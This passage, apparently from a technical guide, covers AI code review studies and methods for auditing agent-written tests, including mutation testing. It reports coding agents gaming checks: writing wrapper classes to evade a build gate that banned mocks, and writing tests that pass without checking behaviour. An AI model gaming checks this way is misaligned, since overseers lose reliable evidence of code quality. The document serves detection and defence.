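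The change may also fail to fix the fault. If a developer reformats line 8 of `apply_discount`, the line has changed but the total can still go below zero. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, tested this on artificial revision histories of small Python programs. A rule that treated a fault as resolved once the line with the review comment was out of date was wrong in 72.9% of the cases where the fault remained. Because the histories were artificial, this figure doesn't show how often the problem occurs in real projects. OpenAI doesn't explain how it decides that a change has addressed a comment.

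OpenAI also reports that over 80% of reactions to the reviewer's comments are positive. Like the ratings of Anthropic's findings, these reactions are voluntary.

### How open-source developers respond

Independent studies of public GitHub projects give a less favourable picture. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied comments by CodeRabbit's reviewer in 239 projects between September 2023 and September 2025. They analysed the 31,073 comments that developers had replied to, and classified the replies with a model they had checked against 297 hand-labelled replies. Developers accepted 36.4% of these comments, discussed 7.3% with colleagues and rejected 56.3%.

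Developers called 43.3% of the rejected comments false alarms. In one case, the reviewer warned that a program would load pages forever, but the server decided when to stop. Another 14.7% of the rejected comments were redundant or outside the scope of the change. The remaining 42.0% were valid suggestions that the developer didn't want, because of either a deliberate compromise or personal preference. One developer declined to add error handling to a prototype. False alarms therefore made up about 24% of all the comments studied, much less than the overall rejection rate.

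The results cover only 9% of the 332,693 comments that CodeRabbit's reviewer made in these projects. They leave out developers who fixed a fault without replying and those who ignored the comment. The acceptance rate rose by about half a percentage point a month, so the average understates the rate at the end.

Lin and colleagues tested whether a model could predict which comments developers would reject before they saw them. Small models trained on earlier replies reached an F1 score of up to 76% (F1 combines precision and recall). Large models given only a prompt reached 64%. A project's past replies may therefore be a better guide to what its developers want than a general model's judgement.

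Two other studies used different measures. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) counted how often someone marked an agent's comment as resolved, across 54,713 comments in 341 popular Python projects. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 278,790 review conversations in 300 projects and measured how many suggested code changes the projects adopted.

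| Study | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cynthia and colleagues | Someone marks the comment as resolved | Copilot 72.9%, Cursor 67.2%, Codex 54.8% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | The author addresses the comment with a code change | 52.7% inside OpenAI |
| Lin and colleagues | The developer's reply accepts the comment | CodeRabbit 36.4% |
| Zhong and colleagues | The project adopts the suggested code | AI agents 16.6%, human reviewers 56.5% |

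The rates differ partly because they measure different things. A developer can mark a comment as resolved with one click without fixing anything, so the resolution rate can overstate how many comments led to fixes. It can also understate how many were accepted. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 unresolved comments that had replies and found that developers had accepted 114 of them. Counting only the comments whose suggested code was adopted is a much stricter test, since a developer can agree with a comment and fix the fault another way.

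The comparison with human reviewers is more informative, because Zhong and colleagues measured both groups in the same projects. Projects were more than three times as likely to adopt a person's suggestion as an agent's. Part of the gap may exist because a colleague is harder to ignore than a bot, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

### Benchmarks on real pull requests

Companies that sell review tools consistently come first in their own benchmarks, as Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) point out in *CodeReviewBench*. CodeReviewBench comes from Martian, known for software that chooses an AI model for each request. Two of the co-authors work for Greptile and Augment, which sell reviewers that the benchmark scores. Greptile came second on precision, and Augment didn't make the top five on any published measure.

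Each day, the benchmark's software collects public pull requests that an AI tool has reviewed. A model lists the tool's suggestions and the issues that developers addressed afterwards, then matches the two lists. Precision is the share of suggestions that match a developer's action, and recall is the share of addressed issues that the tool had raised. The researchers had judged over 500,000 merged pull requests by November 2026. More than half showed no human activity after the review, and the default scoring excludes them.

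Between March 21 and April 20, Cubic had the highest precision, at 75.5%, with a recall of 46.6%. CodeRabbit had the highest recall, at 49.9%, and a precision of about 55%, inferred from its combined scores. Cubic ranks first if precision and recall count equally, but CodeRabbit moves just ahead if recall counts more. Ten of the 15 ranked tools reach the top five under at least one of the five weightings, so the best reviewer for a team depends on how much it minds false alarms.

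Zhang and colleagues also asked experts to judge 150 comments without seeing how the developers had responded. The experts judged that 60.7% of them raised a real issue, and tools with higher benchmark precision generally did better with the experts too (rank correlation 0.69). The recall figures are less reliable because they leave out faults that both the tool and the developers missed, and because some of the fixes happened only because the tool had asked for them.

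Benchmarks built on known bugs measure recall more directly. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) at Nutanix, a cloud infrastructure software company, traced 174 bugs in 11 open-source Python projects back to the pull requests that introduced them. They tested eight reviewers built on four models, the strongest of which was GPT-5.2, along with Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist. The best reviewer found about a third of the bugs. Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1%, although model judges rated 78.0% of its comments as useful. A team that tracked only whether developers liked the comments could easily mistake it for a strong reviewer.

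Yang and colleagues, from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, obtained much higher figures with newer models. Their benchmark has 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source projects and 800 from two private codebases at one large company. The main tests ran every model inside the command-line agent of GitHub Copilot, a Microsoft product. On the open-source tasks, Claude Opus 5 included 71.9% of the known bugs in its top five findings, up from 47.7% for Opus 4.6 five months earlier. It found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before merging and 64.2% of those discovered only afterwards.

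The second figure is the fairer comparison with Pereira and colleagues, whose study also used bugs that had got past review. Yang and colleagues used stronger models, and their agents could search the whole codebase. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (March 2026) instead measured tools against the issues that human reviewers had raised, which may include matters of judgement as well as bugs. Claude Code, Codex and two other tools found about 40% of these issues.

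Yang and colleagues didn't measure precision. Opus 5 wrote about six findings per pull request, and only around one in eight concerned the known bug. The others could be real faults or false alarms, so the 71.9% figure doesn't show whether the reviews were worth reading.

Performance fell by up to 25.5% on the private codebases. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. This difference explained a fifth of the gap in performance. A company with a large private codebase should therefore expect its reviewer to miss more bugs than the public scores suggest.

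## Tests that pass without testing anything

When a reviewer misses a bug, the tests may still catch it, immediately or after a later change. But a passing test is evidence only if it could have failed. The test-suite auditor therefore tries to name, for each test, a fault in the code that would make it fail. The fault has to affect the behaviour the test is named for. Nearly every test fails if the program crashes, so a crash counts only when the test is meant to check just that the program runs. None of the three tests for `apply_discount` meets this standard.

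### Hollow assertions

```python
def test_valid_code_lowers_total():
    assert apply_discount(cart_of(50), "TEN_OFF") is not None
```

This test would pass even if the function added the discount instead of subtracting it. Stating the expected total corrects this.

```python
def test_valid_code_lowers_total():
    assert apply_discount(cart_of(50), "TEN_OFF") == 40
```

The test now fails if the code adds the discount instead of subtracting it, or leaves it out. It still can't detect the missing floor at zero, because taking 10 off a cart worth 50 leaves a total of 40.

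A test can make exact assertions and still pass when the code does nothing useful. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that GPT-5.4 wrote for paperless-ngx, an open-source document archive. The function under test applies a rule to the messages in a mailbox. GPT-5.4 chose a mailbox whose messages the program had already seen, then asserted that the function returned 0, that a call counter stayed at 0 and that both messages were still there. All three are exact comparisons, but a function that only returns 0 satisfies them. The reference test starts with unread messages and checks that the function marks them as read, or that it deletes two of the three messages in the mailbox. A function that only returns 0 fails that test. An auditor therefore has to check the input as well as the assertions.

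A test with a hollow assertion can still be useful as a smoke test, which runs part of the program and checks only that nothing crashes. A smoke test needs no assertion at all, because a missing file or a misspelled name would make it fail. The original test would be a legitimate smoke test if it were named `test_valid_code_does_not_crash`, but its present name leads people to believe that it checks the price.

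### Placeholder tests

```python
def test_expired_code_is_refused():
    pass
```

The corrected version of this empty test uses pytest, a common testing tool for Python.

```python
def test_expired_code_is_refused():
    with pytest.raises(CodeRefused, match="expired"):
        apply_discount(cart_of(50), "LAST_YEAR")
```

This test passes only if the function raises `CodeRefused` with the word "expired" in the message. If someone deleted the expiry check, the function would return a total and the test would fail. The `match` argument matters because the function raises the same exception for codes the customer has already used.

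A placeholder can also contain convincing assertions that never run, like the MBPP assertions that sat inside functions nothing called.

Teams sometimes have good reason to switch a test off for a while.

```python
@pytest.mark.skip(reason="Accounts test server down, ticket 812")
def test_second_use_is_refused():
    apply_discount(cart_of(50, customer="Ana"), "TEN_OFF")
    with pytest.raises(CodeRefused, match="already used"):
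        apply_discount(cart_of(50, customer="Ana"), "TEN_OFF")
```

Pytest reports this test as skipped, not passed, and the test will run again once someone removes the first line. The auditor can use the stated reason to check whether the server is still down. The auditor should object to a skip that has no stated reason, or that the author agent added just after the test began to fail.

### Mock abuse

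```python
def test_discounted_total_is_correct():
    with patch.object(price_calculator, "subtract", return_value=40):
        assert apply_discount(cart_of(50), "TEN_OFF") == 40
```

The mock would hide a wrong starting price as well as any fault in the calculator. The test would still fail if the function ignored the calculator's result, but it doesn't check that the total is correct. The corrected version runs the real calculator.

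```python
def test_discounted_total_is_correct():
    assert apply_discount(cart_of(4), "TEN_OFF") == 0
```

The cart is now worth 4 because the corrected `test_valid_code_lowers_total` already covers an ordinary cart. This version fails on the author agent's code, which returns −6 because the floor is missing.

Other mocks make a test better. In the next example, `shop` is the file that contains `apply_discount`.

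```python
def test_code_works_on_its_last_day():
    with patch.object(shop, "today", return_value=date(2026, 12, 31)):
        assert apply_discount(cart_of(50), "ENDS_DEC_31") == 40
```

The mock replaces only the calendar, so the real expiry check and subtraction still run. If someone changed `<` to `<=` in the expiry check, customers would lose the last day of every offer, and this test would fail. Without the mock, the test could catch this bug only if it ran on the offer's last day.

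A mock for a payment service is legitimate for similar reasons. Tests shouldn't charge real cards, and a mock can decline a payment on demand to show how the shop responds. But *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) points out that a test with a mock is only as good as how closely the mock matches the real component, and the two can diverge. If the payment company changed the format of its replies, the mocked tests would keep passing while real sales failed. A team therefore also needs a few tests that contact the real service or a trial version of it.

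### Expected values copied from the output

Suppose the author agent runs `apply_discount` on a cart worth 4, sees the result and turns it into a test.

```python
def test_small_cart():
    assert apply_discount(cart_of(4), "TEN_OFF") == -6
```

It is easy to name faults that would make this test fail, since almost any new mistake in the calculation would change the −6. But the −6 is itself the result of an existing mistake. Correcting that mistake would also make the test fail, and the next author agent might respond by restoring the bug.

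An auditor therefore also has to check whether each expected value follows from the specification. The 40 in the corrected test does, because a code worth 10 should reduce 50 to 40, but the −6 contradicts requirement 3. It doesn't matter whether the author agent worked out a value or copied it, as long as someone can derive it independently. If the specification doesn't settle a value, the auditor should ask the specification's owner.

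*All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) cites controlled experiments in which assertions written by language models often recorded what a program did instead of what it should do, so the tests passed even when the code was wrong. *Maintaining Code Quality at Agent Speed*, by Salesforce engineers Sharma and Garrote, warns of the same problem when one agent writes both the code and the tests, because the tests then repeat whatever the agent misunderstood.

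Copying expected values from a program's output is the right method when that program defines correct behaviour. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Meta, requires agents to rebuild 200 programs without seeing the source code, and its tests take their expected values from the original programs. A team restructuring old code can likewise record the code's output first and compare it with the new output. The recording will preserve any old bugs, so the test's name should make clear that it checks for changes.

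### Checking only that a call was made

The specification for `apply_discount` requires it to log each use. This test replaces the logging function and checks how `apply_discount` calls it.

```python
def test_use_is_logged():
    cart = cart_of(50)
    with patch.object(shop, "log_use") as log_use:
        apply_discount(cart, "TEN_OFF")
    log_use.assert_called_once_with("TEN_OFF", cart.customer)
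```

The test fails if someone deletes the call, logs the use twice or passes the wrong customer. Each of these breaches requirement 4, so the test is sound, but `log_use` needs its own test to show that it writes the entry.

Checking only that `apply_discount` called `subtract` would be a poor test of the total, because the function could call `subtract`, discard the answer and still pass. The test would also fail if a programmer replaced the calculator with another that worked equally well. A call is worth checking when it has an effect that someone outside the function needs, such as a log entry, a payment or an email. When the call is only a step towards a result, the test should check the result.

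`test_use_is_logged` doesn't detect that the code discards the exception, because the mock never raises one. To detect this, the test would have to make the mock raise a `LogError` and check that the sale doesn't go through unrecorded. This is another good use of a mock, since making the real log fail on demand is much harder.

### How often agents add mocks

Hora and Robbes examined 1,254,878 commits from 2025 in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript repositories that contained configuration files for Claude, Copilot or Cursor. They counted a commit as an agent's if its author or co-author field named a coding agent, which gave 48,563 agent commits. Code that an agent wrote but a person committed under only their own name was therefore counted as non-agent work.

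The agents added or changed test files in 23% of their commits, compared with 13% for non-agent commits. They added mocks in 36% of those test commits (3,934 of 11,035), compared with 26% for non-agent test commits (40,966 of 158,326).

Part of this gap may reflect which projects use agents most, so Hora and Robbes also compared agents with other committers within the same repository. In the 179 repositories with at least 50 agent commits, the median share of test commits that added mocks was 36% for agents and 28% for others. In the 282 repositories with 10 to 49 agent commits, the medians were 27% and 24%, and the difference was negligible by the study's measure of effect size. Agents seem to add mocks more often than other committers in repositories where they commit a lot, but the gap is smaller than the overall figures suggest.

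Some of the remaining difference could depend on whether a commit adds new tests or edits existing ones. A commit counted only if it introduced a new name containing a word such as "mock", "fake" or "stub", or used certain standard mocking commands, and someone editing an existing test can often reuse the mocks already there. *Human-Agent versus Human Pull Requests* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) found that when pull requests changed code and tests together, those involving agents added new tests more often than human-only ones (68% against 55%) and modified existing tests less often (21% against 44%).

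Programmers call any stand-in a "mock", but the testing literature distinguishes several kinds. The next table covers the 496 repositories in which an agent had added at least one stand-in. For each kind, it shows the share of these repositories where agents had used it at least once, and the share where other committers had.

| Kind | Purpose | Agents | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock | Checks that the code calls it correctly | 95% | 91% |
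| Spy | Records calls for the test to inspect | 33% | 51% |
| Fake | Works, but in a simplified way | 32% | 57% |
| Dummy | Fills a gap, with no set behaviour | 19% | 40% |

Stubs, which return preset answers, were also among the least common for both groups. Hora and Robbes suggest that agents use a narrower range of stand-ins, but agents also had fewer chances to use each kind. In the repositories with 10 to 49 agent commits, agents made a median of one commit that added mocks, while others made a median of 12. The study also identified each kind by its name in the code, so a fake named `mock_database` would count as a mock.

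A count of mocks can't show how many are abuses. A commit would count once for adding either the mock calendar in `test_code_works_on_its_last_day` or the mock calculator in `test_discounted_total_is_correct`, although the calendar makes its test possible and the calculator makes its test pointless. To tell them apart, someone has to work out what each test claims to check and whether the mock replaces it. Hora and Robbes leave that to future work, so the gap between 36% and 26% is only a reason to read agents' mocks closely.

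### Whether agents' tests are weaker than people's

Banik and colleagues examined 86,156 changes to test files in pull requests by five coding agents between December 2024 and July 2025, and found that 80.2% contained no explicit checks or only weak ones, such as checking that a value exists. They read only the added lines, so if an agent changed a test's setup and left its good checks alone, the change counted as having no checks.

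The figures for newly created files avoid this problem, and they show that the share with strong checks ranged from 18% for OpenAI's Codex to 67% for Claude Code. These agents are more than a year old, and Banik and colleagues did not compare their tests with human-written ones, but the gap still shows how much the choice of agent can matter. The instructions may matter too. Across all the changes, 25.6% of those for bug fixes had strong checks, compared with 18.2% of those for new features.

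Changes that checked only that calls were made, or only compared the output with a saved copy, were hard to classify. Banik and colleagues counted both as weak, but counting them as strong would lower the overall weak share by less than one percentage point.

*Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) compared 179,732 test files from agents' pull requests with 24,941 from people's. It classed 85.4% of agents' assertions and 88.1% of people's as strong. But the program used to find assertions recognised only those written as method calls, such as `assertEqual`, and missed the plain `assert` statements common in pytest. It found assertions in only 16% of the agent files and 7% of the human files. Jhanglani and colleagues acknowledge that this invalidates a direct comparison of assertion strength.

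In their data, agents used unusual inputs more often than people did. Zero appeared as an input in 27.7% of agents' files and 11.2% of people's, and an empty list or dictionary in 14.9% and 8.1%. Agents covered an average of 0.62 types of unusual input per file, against 0.32 for people. The program missed values that a test stored in a variable before using them, so it may have undercounted people's unusual inputs. Still, agents seem to test the standard awkward values quite thoroughly.

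Agents did worse than people on stability. Their files contained an average of 0.41 patterns associated with flaky tests (tests that can pass and fail on the same code), compared with 0.30 in people's files. These patterns, such as random numbers or file access, are warning signs, and the published rates don't show how many tests gave inconsistent results.

*Testing with AI Agents* (Yoshimoto, Fujita and colleagues, 2026) compared individual tests in TypeScript projects. Agents' tests had a median of two assertions, compared with one in people's tests. They were similar in length and had simpler logic. The study counted a test as an agent's only if every line was still the agent's in the latest release. If a person had fixed an assertion that checked nothing, the test counted as human, and deleted tests weren't counted. The agents' tests may therefore look better than they were when submitted.

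Yoshimoto and colleagues also measured coverage, the share of the code that runs during the tests, in three projects. In one, agents' test commits raised the coverage of branches (the alternative paths through the code) by an average of 0.183 percentage points, compared with 0.008 for people's. In another, people's commits raised it by 0.213 points and agents' by 0.006. The three projects had 59 agent commits in total, too few to establish which group does better. Coverage also doesn't measure whether a test checks the code's results. The hollow `test_valid_code_lowers_total` runs nearly all of `apply_discount`, so it adds as much coverage as its corrected version.

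The study closest to counting placeholder tests is by Milanese and colleagues. They compared 6,582 pull requests that people made with agents to 3,122 that people made without them. A similar share included tests (42.9% with agents and 40.0% without), but tests made up 32.7% of the changed lines with agents and 18.5% without. For each pull request that changed tests, they used a detection program to count ten kinds of "test smells", or signs of poor tests, before and after the change. These included empty tests, ignored tests and "unknown" tests, which have no assertion.

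Milanese and colleagues found no meaningful difference between agents' pull requests and people's. Some averages are higher for agents, who added 4.1 unknown tests per pull request against 1.9 for people, but one pull request accounts for 7,624 of the agents' unknown tests, and without it their average would be about 1.4. The average number of empty tests barely changed in either group. The figures for ignored tests are doubtful, because the row for pull requests involving agents is identical to the row for a different smell.

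All four studies classify tests largely by their form, which can be misleading, as `apply_discount` shows. Under Banik and colleagues' definitions, a new file containing the three original `apply_discount` tests would probably count as strong, because `== 40` compares a value. The program used by Jhanglani and colleagues would not recognise either assertion. The test smells include the empty test but not mock abuse. These studies therefore give little support to the idea that agents write worse tests than people, but they also can't show that agents' tests would catch more faults.

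Raghavendra and colleagues tested this more directly by replacing the relevant code with a version that did nothing and rerunning the agents' tests. They also checked whether the tests covered everything the task required. On 90 test-writing tasks, the best system, GPT-5.4 in Codex, met the full standard 44% of the time. When top models' tests still passed without the working code, the usual cause was a broad set of tests with weak assertions. Agents checked what a function should do but rarely what it shouldn't do or what should stay unchanged. Better models wrote fewer, more precisely targeted tests, so a long list of new tests is not good evidence of quality.

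### Whether writing tests helps agents solve problems

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, found little sign that author agents produce better code when they write tests. They studied six models on the same 500 issues from open-source Python projects. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for 2.4% of the issues and solved 71.8%. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them for 83.6% and solved 74.4%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%.

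Those models differ in many other ways, so Chen and colleagues also changed the instructions and ran four of the models again.

| Model | New instruction | Issues solved | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 → 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 → 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no new tests | 317 → 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no new tests | 300 → 291 | −32.9% |

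None of the changes in issues solved was statistically significant. GPT-5.2's total didn't change, but it solved 27 issues that it had failed before and failed 27 that it had solved. The results don't prove that tests are useless to the agent, because for Kimi they are compatible with anything from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, and the agents could still run the projects' existing tests.

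The contents of the test files help explain the weak effect. On the issues it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 20 print statements and only five assertions. Printing a value shows what the code does while the agent is working, but it can't make a test fail later. If such a file reaches the pull request, the auditor should ask the author agent to delete it or turn the useful prints into assertions.

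Chen and colleagues measured only whether the agent solved the issue it was given, so their experiment doesn't measure the main benefit of a permanent test, which is catching mistakes in later changes, possibly by other agents.

### Enforcing a ban on mocks

Teams can write rules about mocks into their agents' instruction files, but few do. Hora and Robbes searched GitHub in October 2025 and found about 112,000 `CLAUDE.md` files. Around 102,000 mentioned tests, and 13,000 mentioned mocks. One project, browser-use, tells agents never to mock anything except the language model. Agents had made five commits there that added mocks, and two of them seemed to break this rule.

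Sharma and Garrote describe the same problem at Salesforce, where their team's agents kept writing tests that relied on mocks. Telling the agents not to rely on mocks worked some of the time. The team then added a deterministic gate that failed the build if a pull request contained a prohibited pattern.

Some agents then bypassed the gate by writing thin wrappers that did the same job as a mock. In the shop's tests, a wrapper might look like this:

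```python
class SimpleCalculator:
    def subtract(self, price, discount):
        return 40
```

A gate that searches for `patch` and `Mock` would miss this class, just as a linter can miss code that discards an exception in a different way. A verifier agent could notice that a test using the class still passes when the real calculator is broken. Sharma and Garrote don't report how many mocks the gate stopped or how often agents evaded it.

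A complete ban would also block the mock calendar and the mock payment service. The shop could instead give the gate a short list of components that tests may replace, such as the clock and outside services, and require a person to approve additions.

Programs can also directly detect tests that check very little. While building *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues had agents write tests and then ran those tests on a dummy program. They discarded any test that the dummy passed, because it wasn't checking much. They also gave the agents feedback from these runs and from a linter that flags weak patterns, such as checking only that a program reported success. This cut the average share of tests that the dummy could pass from 18.5% to 3.7%. *ProgramGym* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar filter and also runs each test repeatedly to remove those with inconsistent results.

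A dummy catches only the emptiest tests. If a dummy version of `apply_discount` always returned `None`, the placeholder test would pass and the filter would remove it. The hollow assertion and the test with the mock calculator would both fail, so the filter would keep them. Exposing those two requires a smaller fault, such as a plus sign in place of a minus in the price calculator. Mutation testing is based on this idea.

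## Auditing a test suite by breaking the code

Line coverage, a common measure of a test suite, records which lines run during the tests. It can reveal a missing test, because no test can check a line that never runs. The three original tests for `apply_discount` never reach the lines that refuse a discount code, so a coverage report would flag those lines. But coverage can't reveal a hollow test, because it doesn't record whether the test checks the result. Deleting the assertion from `test_valid_code_lowers_total` wouldn't lower its coverage.

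A test can also catch new faults without adding coverage, for example by running the same lines on a different input. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that wrote 571 tests that each caught a planted fault the existing tests had missed. Of these, 277 added no line coverage, so a team that kept only tests that raise coverage would have discarded nearly half of them.

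Coverage is more useful for comparing models than for comparing one model's test suites. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had 11 models write more than 100,000 tests for open-source Java code. Models whose tests covered more branches also tended to detect more planted faults (correlation 0.82). Among suites written by the same model, the correlation was usually below 0.2.

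### Mutation testing

Mutation testing directly measures how well a test suite detects faults. A tool makes a copy of the program with one small fault, called a mutant, and runs the tests on it. If any test fails, the suite has detected the mutant. If every test passes, the mutant has survived, and a programmer could make the same mistake in the real code without any test failing. The tool then discards the copy and repeats the process with another fault. All the tests must pass on the original program first, because a test that was already failing provides no evidence that the suite detected a fault.

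The result is a mutation score:

mutation score = mutants detected / mutants that change the program's behaviour

The author agent's code isn't ready for this, because one of the corrected tests fails on it. Suppose the author agent first adds the missing floor, just after the subtraction:

```python
    if cart.total < 0:
        cart.total = 0
```

The repaired suite contains the three corrected tests, plus `test_second_use_is_refused` (switched back on now that the accounts server works) and `test_use_is_logged`. The table shows the results when the auditor plants five faults, one at a time. The last fault changes the minus sign inside the price calculator to a plus.

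| Planted fault | Original three tests | Repaired suite |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the expiry comparison (`<` becomes `>`) | Two fail, by accident | All five fail |
| Delete the expiry check | All pass | `test_expired_code_is_refused` fails |
| Drop the single-use check | All pass | `test_second_use_is_refused` fails |
| Remove the log entry | All pass | `test_use_is_logged` fails |
| Add the discount instead of subtracting it | All pass | Both tests of the total fail |

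Only the first fault makes any of the original tests fail, and it does so by accident. With the comparison reversed, the function rejects every code that is still valid, so the two tests that call it stop with an error. Neither is meant to check expiry, and the empty test that is meant to check it still passes. Deleting the expiry check makes no test fail, because it lets expired codes through without affecting valid ones. Even the addition goes undetected, because 60 is not `None` and the mock calculator still returns 40.

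The repaired suite detects all five faults, but it still has gaps. If `<` becomes `<=` in the expiry check, codes stop working on their last day, yet all five tests still pass. Adding `test_code_works_on_its_last_day` would catch this change. The suite also doesn't check the discarded exception, because none of the five tests makes the log fail. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) warns that a high mutation score doesn't establish that tests check boundaries or error paths. Mutation testing is also poor at revealing missing requirements, because it only changes code that already exists.

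### Faults that change nothing

Some mutants behave exactly like the original code, so no test can detect them. For example, if the new floor used `<=` in place of `<`, it would also set a total of zero to zero, which changes nothing. If the shop counted this mutant along with the five faults in the table, the repaired suite would score 5/6, or 83%, even though it detected every real fault.

These are called equivalent mutants, and the formula leaves them out. But whether two programs always behave the same is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can answer correctly in every case. Someone has to judge the doubtful mutants, or the auditor will ask for tests that nobody can write.

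Language models can do part of the work of spotting equivalent mutants. Foster and colleagues checked 381 mutants by hand and found that 137 were equivalent. In 93 of the 381, the model that wrote the mutant had added only a comment, such as one describing a nonexistent bug. A second model, asked to spot the equivalent mutants, reached a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.47. When an ordinary program first stripped out the added comments and removed identical copies, precision rose to 0.95 and recall to 0.96. Foster and colleagues attribute these high figures to how obvious most of the cases were. On Java and C programs, *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) found that methods based on language models scored higher than the ten older techniques it tested.

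### The auditor's procedure

A test-suite auditor can follow five steps that combine reading with planting faults in the code. Each step has a part suited to an ordinary program and a part that needs a model.

| Step | Ordinary program | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search for empty and skipped tests | Lists them all | Judges whether the reason for a skip still holds |
| 2. Read each assertion against its requirement | Lists tests without assertions | Works out whether the input and the assertion could expose a breach |
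| 3. List what is mocked | Finds the standard mocking commands | Finds home-made stand-ins, and judges whether a mock replaces the behaviour under test |
| 4. Plant faults where doubt remains | Makes routine changes, runs the tests and restores the code | Chooses faults that would break a particular requirement |
| 5. Report the survivors | Records which tests ran and passed | Removes equivalent mutants and explains what the others would do to users |

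Given the right patterns, programs are better at the searches because they don't skip files. Jhanglani and colleagues used a program to grade the assertions in more than 200,000 test files.

Planting faults comes late because it is slow. If a test suite takes five minutes, running it on 100 mutants one after another takes more than eight hours. The auditor can save time by breaking only the changed code and running only the tests that reach it.

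An ordinary program should also run the tests and record the results, because an agent may run the wrong code. The Codex reviewer in Farrag's experiment, for example, usually tested its own fix instead of the submitted code. The faults should go into a disposable copy of the code so that none can end up in the pull request.

Leith (2026), in *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests*, describes a planted fault that confirmed a suspected weakness in a test. A function looked up an image in three ways, starting with an exact match on its full path and ending with a partial match. One test was meant to show that the exact match took priority, but its data contained only one image, so the partial match would have found the same one. The test still passed when the exact match was disabled. Adding a second image with a similar path would correct the test.

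A finding should name the fault, the requirement it breaks and the tests that should have failed. For the shop, a finding might read: "With the call to `log_use` removed, all three tests pass. Requirement 4 has no working test." The author agent can reproduce this in seconds, which makes it much harder to dismiss than an opinion that the tests look weak.

### How many faults agents' tests detect

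The most demanding benchmark, *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), gave agents a specification and no code, and asked them to write a complete test suite for each of 165 command-line applications. It ran the suites on an average of 74 mutants per application, each of which broke one requirement. The same models also built the applications from the same specifications. In the table, a valid test is one that passes on the correct program.

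| Model | Mutants detected | Valid tests | Benchmark tests passed by the model's own programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

The stronger models understood the specifications well enough to build programs that mostly worked, but their tests missed about half or more of the faults. Unclear specifications don't explain the missed faults. When GPT-5.6 Sol could also run the correct program, its share of valid tests rose to 98.4%, but it detected only 38.1% of the mutants.

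Many suites were too small or left out combinations of inputs. One search tool had to accept several files at once, and a mutant ignored the second file. Sol's tests supplied only one file at a time, so they missed the mutant, while Opus's tests detected it. Weak assertions also let mutants go undetected. Another mutant produced a script for the wrong command shell, and Opus's test passed because it checked only that the script was long and mentioned certain commands.

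The low scores partly result from the benchmark's design. Its builders refined the mutants until 73% of them failed exactly one test in the reference suite, which typically has hundreds of tests. An ordinary mutant, such as a changed plus sign in a calculator, is much easier to detect, so a score of 55% here can't be compared with a score from another study.

Agents look better when their tests are compared with human-written ones. Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, removed the tests from 240 open-source projects and had Claude Code, Codex and Cursor write new ones. All three agents' suites detected more mutants on average than the human suites. Their lead shrank on larger projects, where Codex only matched the human tests.

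Much of the agents' advantage came from writing more tests, with Claude Code typically writing more than seven times as many as people had. Pasternak and colleagues also replaced each function with one that did nothing useful, and Claude Code had the highest average share of tests that still passed.

Leith compared individual tests, so a larger suite had no advantage. The agent-written tests came from a tool that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had built from scratch, and the human-written ones came from two Python projects, Django and Pandas. Claude's tests detected 53.2% of the mutants of the code they accompanied, compared with 48.0% for Django's and 45.0% for Pandas's. The comparison covers only one language and one family of models, but it gives no sign that the agent's tests were weaker.

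*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) measured tests that agents added while resolving issues in open-source Python projects. Across 271 tasks, these tests detected 68.1% of the mutants planted in the code the agents had changed, compared with 45.6% for the tests already in the same files and 77.1% for the benchmark's hidden tests.

No mutation score establishes that a test suite is good enough. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites evidence that suites that detect more mutants also tend to detect more real faults, but Leith cites a study that found only a weak link between suites of the same size. A score can also hide a specific defect. One test in Leith's sample detected 57% of its mutants, most of which changed the surrounding code, even though it checked only one of the two branches it should have. The mutant that survived in the unchecked branch revealed this gap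 better than the score did.

Low scores can still help an auditor decide where to look. Leith selected the 42 tests with the lowest scores from the Claude-written tool, and AI agents found defects in five of them. They found none in the 25 tests with the highest scores.

### When the code is already wrong

Mutation testing measures how well tests detect changes to the code's present behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is right. `test_small_cart`, which expected a total of −6, would detect the plus sign in the calculator and count as a strong test. An auditor that skipped step 2 and only planted faults would approve the test.

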